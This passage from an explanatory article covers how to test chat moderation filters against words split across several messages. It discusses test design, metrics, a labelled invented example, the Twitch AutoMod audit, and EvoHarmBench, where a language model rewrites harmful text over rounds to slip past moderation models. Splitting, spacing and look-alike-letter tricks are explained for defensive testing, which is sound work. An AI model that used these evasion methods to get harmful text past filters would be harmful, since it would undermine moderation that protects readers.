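Splitting 300 different words and phrases once each is a better test than splitting ten words 30 ways each. If a filter has trouble with "pineapple", it may fail on all 30 versions, and the tester would count one weakness 30 times.

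The test set also needs an equal number of innocent sequences, preferably real sentences that players typed over several lines. These should match the split messages in length, number of pieces and timing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes an older collection of chatbot conversations that lacked this matching. Every harmful conversation had three user messages and every harmless one had one, so a program could separate them perfectly by counting messages. For their own test set, the researchers paired harmful conversations with harmless ones on the same topics, all eight turns long.

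Invented conversations may be too tidy to replace real ones. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) set a detector's threshold using harmless conversations written by a language model. The detector then wrongly flagged more than 90% of real ones.

A few innocent sequences should be difficult. People usually break a sentence between words, so a filter could do well on the test just by flagging odd fragments. Useful examples include a harmless word split in two, such as "he" and "llo", and accidental matches, such as a countdown from ten or, if "banana" is blocked, "urban" followed by "an apartment". The tester can also send the pieces of the blocked word in the wrong order. "An", "a" and "ban" spell "anaban", so a filter that flags them is probably reacting to the short lines.

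Each test sequence should have a new user ID. Otherwise, the filter might join the end of one test to the beginning of the next. A studio testing its own system can also supply artificial timestamps, so it doesn't have to wait 90 seconds to test a 90-second gap.

### Three measures

The usual message-by-message scores don't work well here. If a filter blocks only the final "a" of "banana", has it caught one message out of three or the whole word? It makes more sense to count by sequence:

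- **Recall per sequence** is the share of split messages that the filter flags by the last piece.
- **Fragments delivered before detection** is the number of pieces that readers saw before the filter acted. If the filter delivers "ban" and "an" and blocks "a", the number is two. A missed sequence counts as fully delivered.
- **False alarms per 1,000 innocent sequences** is the number of harmless sequences in which the filter flags at least one piece, scaled to 1,000.

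The second measure matters most for content that is easy to guess from its beginning. For a phone number, the tester could count digits instead, because nine of ten digits reveal much more than three do.

### A worked example with made-up results

Suppose a studio compares its message-level filter with a version that also joins each author's messages from the past 60 seconds. It sends both filters the same 300 split messages, each in three pieces, and 300 matching innocent sequences. All the results below are invented:

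| | Message-level filter | With joining |
|---|---|---|
| Caught when the pieces come a few seconds apart | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Caught when other players write in between | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Caught when the sender waits 90 seconds between pieces | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Recall per sequence | 2% | 67% |
| Average fragments delivered, out of 3 | 2.97 | 2.31 |
| Innocent sequences flagged | 1 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
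| False alarms per 1,000 innocent sequences | 3 | 23 |

The message-level filter catches a few sequences because one piece is itself a blocked word. For example, if "apple" is also on the list, the filter stops the sequence "pi", "ne", "apple" at the third message.

The joining filter's recall is 67% because it catches every sequence sent within a minute and almost none sent more slowly. Without the slow sequences, recall would have been 100%, so the total depends as much on the test set as on the filter. The three separate rows are more useful because they show that the studio should consider a longer time limit and that messages from other players cause no trouble.

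The joining filter raises recall much more than it lowers the average number of fragments delivered. When it catches a word, readers have usually already seen two of the three pieces. A studio that looked only at recall could easily overestimate how much the filter protects readers.

With 300 sequences, the studio's measured recall of 67% has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 72%. The false alarm rate is less certain. Seven false alarms in 300 sequences is 23 per 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47. If players send 500 innocent sequences an hour, the filter could raise between about six and 24 false alarms an hour.

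A perfect score has a margin of error too. Suppose the studio runs another 300 fast sequences and the filter misses none. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a run would be:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.049

That is about one in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. In general, if a filter misses nothing in n trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000, the studio would need about 3,000 trials without a miss. The same rule applies to false alarms.

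These margins are valid only if the sequences are a random sample of those the studio wants to know about. They don't account for tricks that nobody thought to include.

A studio can easily get more innocent sequences by replaying a week of old chat through both filters and having people read only what the new one flags. Some of the flagged sequences will be real split messages, which can then go into the test set.

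### The Twitch audit: testing a filter from outside

Outsiders can sometimes test a commercial platform's live filter, though they can't install a test copy. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod this way, which streamers on the video platform Twitch use to moderate their live chat.

The researchers set up streams that only they could see, so no one else would read the hateful messages. One automated account sent messages, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod held back and why. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four existing collections of hateful and harmless text, mostly with the relevant filters at their strictest setting.

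Some messages reached neither of the recording accounts. Many contained well-known slurs, so Twitch had probably removed them before AutoMod checked them. The researchers found the missing messages by comparing their records with the list of messages sent. Any outside test should do the same, because a missing message can otherwise look like a fault in the test software.

Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly blocked about 16% of the harmless ones. The share of hateful comments it caught ranged from about 6% in a collection of veiled hate speech to 41% in one written to fool classifiers. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of collections and doesn't measure how much hate gets through in ordinary Twitch chat. The comparison with language models is more informative. On a balanced sample of 10,000 comments, AutoMod caught 24% of the hateful ones, while seven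 models given Twitch's written rules caught between 72% and 86%.

Several smaller experiments resembled metamorphic tests. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs, AutoMod blocked all of them. They also put 20 sensitive words and phrases into positive or educational sentences, which Twitch's rules allow, and AutoMod blocked 98.5% of the sentences at the strictest setting.

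Another experiment altered 50 offensive phrases that AutoMod had blocked every time. With spaces added inside words, AutoMod blocked only 11 of the 50, or 22%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 35%. A filter that often fails to rejoin "ban ana" within one message seems unlikely to rejoin it across two.

The audit didn't test split messages directly. In the closest experiment, the researchers sent 100 hateful comments by themselves, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless comments, it blocked the same 35. They concluded that AutoMod doesn't use the conversation as context. That is probably right, but the harmless comments were unrelated to the hateful ones, so a filter that did use context might also have blocked the same 35. A split message would be a better test, because a filter can catch it only by checking the later pieces together with the earlier ones.

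Twitch's own tools would make such a test fairly easy. Streamers can add words to a blocklist for their channel, so a tester could block "banana" in a private stream, then send it whole and split across several messages. This would show whether the blocklist catches split words, though not whether AutoMod's classifier does. It would also avoid posting hateful text, which broke Twitch's terms of service. Shukla and colleagues argue that an American court case, *Sandvig v. Barr*, protects this kind of research, and they reported their findings to Twitch before publishing.

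The researchers stayed below Twitch's limit of 20 messages in 30 seconds, but Twitch still repeatedly banned their accounts, and they had to create 30. An account that keeps sending two-letter messages, as this test requires, might look even more like spam. If Twitch blocked the final "a", the tester would need to send innocent fragments at the same speed to find out whether Twitch had detected "banana" or was stopping a suspicious account. Outsiders also don't know how long a filter keeps earlier messages, so they would have to leave long pauses between sequences. With two minutes after each of 600 sequences, the pauses alone would take 20 hours.

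The audit covered one platform, in English. It ran in December 2024 and January 2025, so AutoMod may work differently now, but the audit's design is still worth copying.

### Will the filter catch new kinds of split?

A studio that finds failures will want to train its filter on them, and this can appear to work very well. When Wang and colleagues retrained a classifier with 300 of the altered texts that had fooled it, its error rates on MTTM's alterations fell from 12–81.4% to 0–5.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary text hardly changed, dropping from 91.5% to 91.2%.

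But the researchers tested the retrained classifier on the same kinds of alteration, so the results show that it learned those tricks, not how it would handle a new one. They also warn that their relations could go out of date as users change their methods.

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*. They trained a spam filter on text messages with two kinds of alteration (extra characters and invisible characters), then tried it on seven other kinds. For comparison, they trained a second version on all nine.

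On five alterations that also changed ordinary letters or spaces, the first version was at most 2.3 percentage points behind the second. The gap was 19.8 points for messages containing letters from other alphabets that look the same as English ones. Training on other tricks raised the share of these messages the first version caught from 41.3% to 79.7%, but the second version caught 99.5%.

A studio could do the same with split messages by training one model on words cut into two or three pieces and another on every kind of split in its collection, then comparing them on the kinds the first model hasn't seen. New cut points would probably be an easy test, much like the five similar alterations. Filler lines, letters spelled out as "bravo" and "alpha", or a description divided over several messages would be harder. If the first model does much worse on one of these, the studio can expect similar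 trouble with a trick neither model has seen.

All versions of a word should also go into the same set, either training or test. If the training data include "ban" and "ana", and the test includes "b" and "anana", the model may have learned about "banana" rather than about splitting. A joining filter with fixed rules also needs to be tested on sequences its designers haven't seen, because they learn from the examples they have seen.

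Any fixed test is easier for a filter to handle than a user who can keep trying. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful Chinese texts, check whether a moderation model caught them, and revise its approach over 12 rounds. A rewrite counted as a success only if the harmful meaning was still recognisable. On average, seven leading models missed 38.4% of the original texts and 80.3% after rewriting. Most of the increase came in the early rounds.

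The originals had already passed a real platform's filter, so even the 38.4% is higher than it would be for ordinary harmful text. The results also depend on which model does the rewriting. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 73% of the texts from one rewriting model but 39.9% from another. The rewriting model also had access to the moderator's reasons for each decision, which ordinary users rarely get.

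Training on ordinary moderation data barely helped models catch split messages. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 labelled examples from a real platform. On the rewritten messages, this training lowered one model's miss rate from 92.2% to 89.1% and made the other two models slightly worse.

EvoHarmBench checks every text separately, so it can't test split messages as it stands. A studio could build a similar loop on a test copy of its own filter, with a program that changes the cuts, pauses and filler after each attempt. A split should count as a success only if people can still read the word. Jian and colleagues didn't measure false positives, but a studio should rerun the innocent sequences after every change to the filter, because the easiest way to stop the program is to block more of everything.
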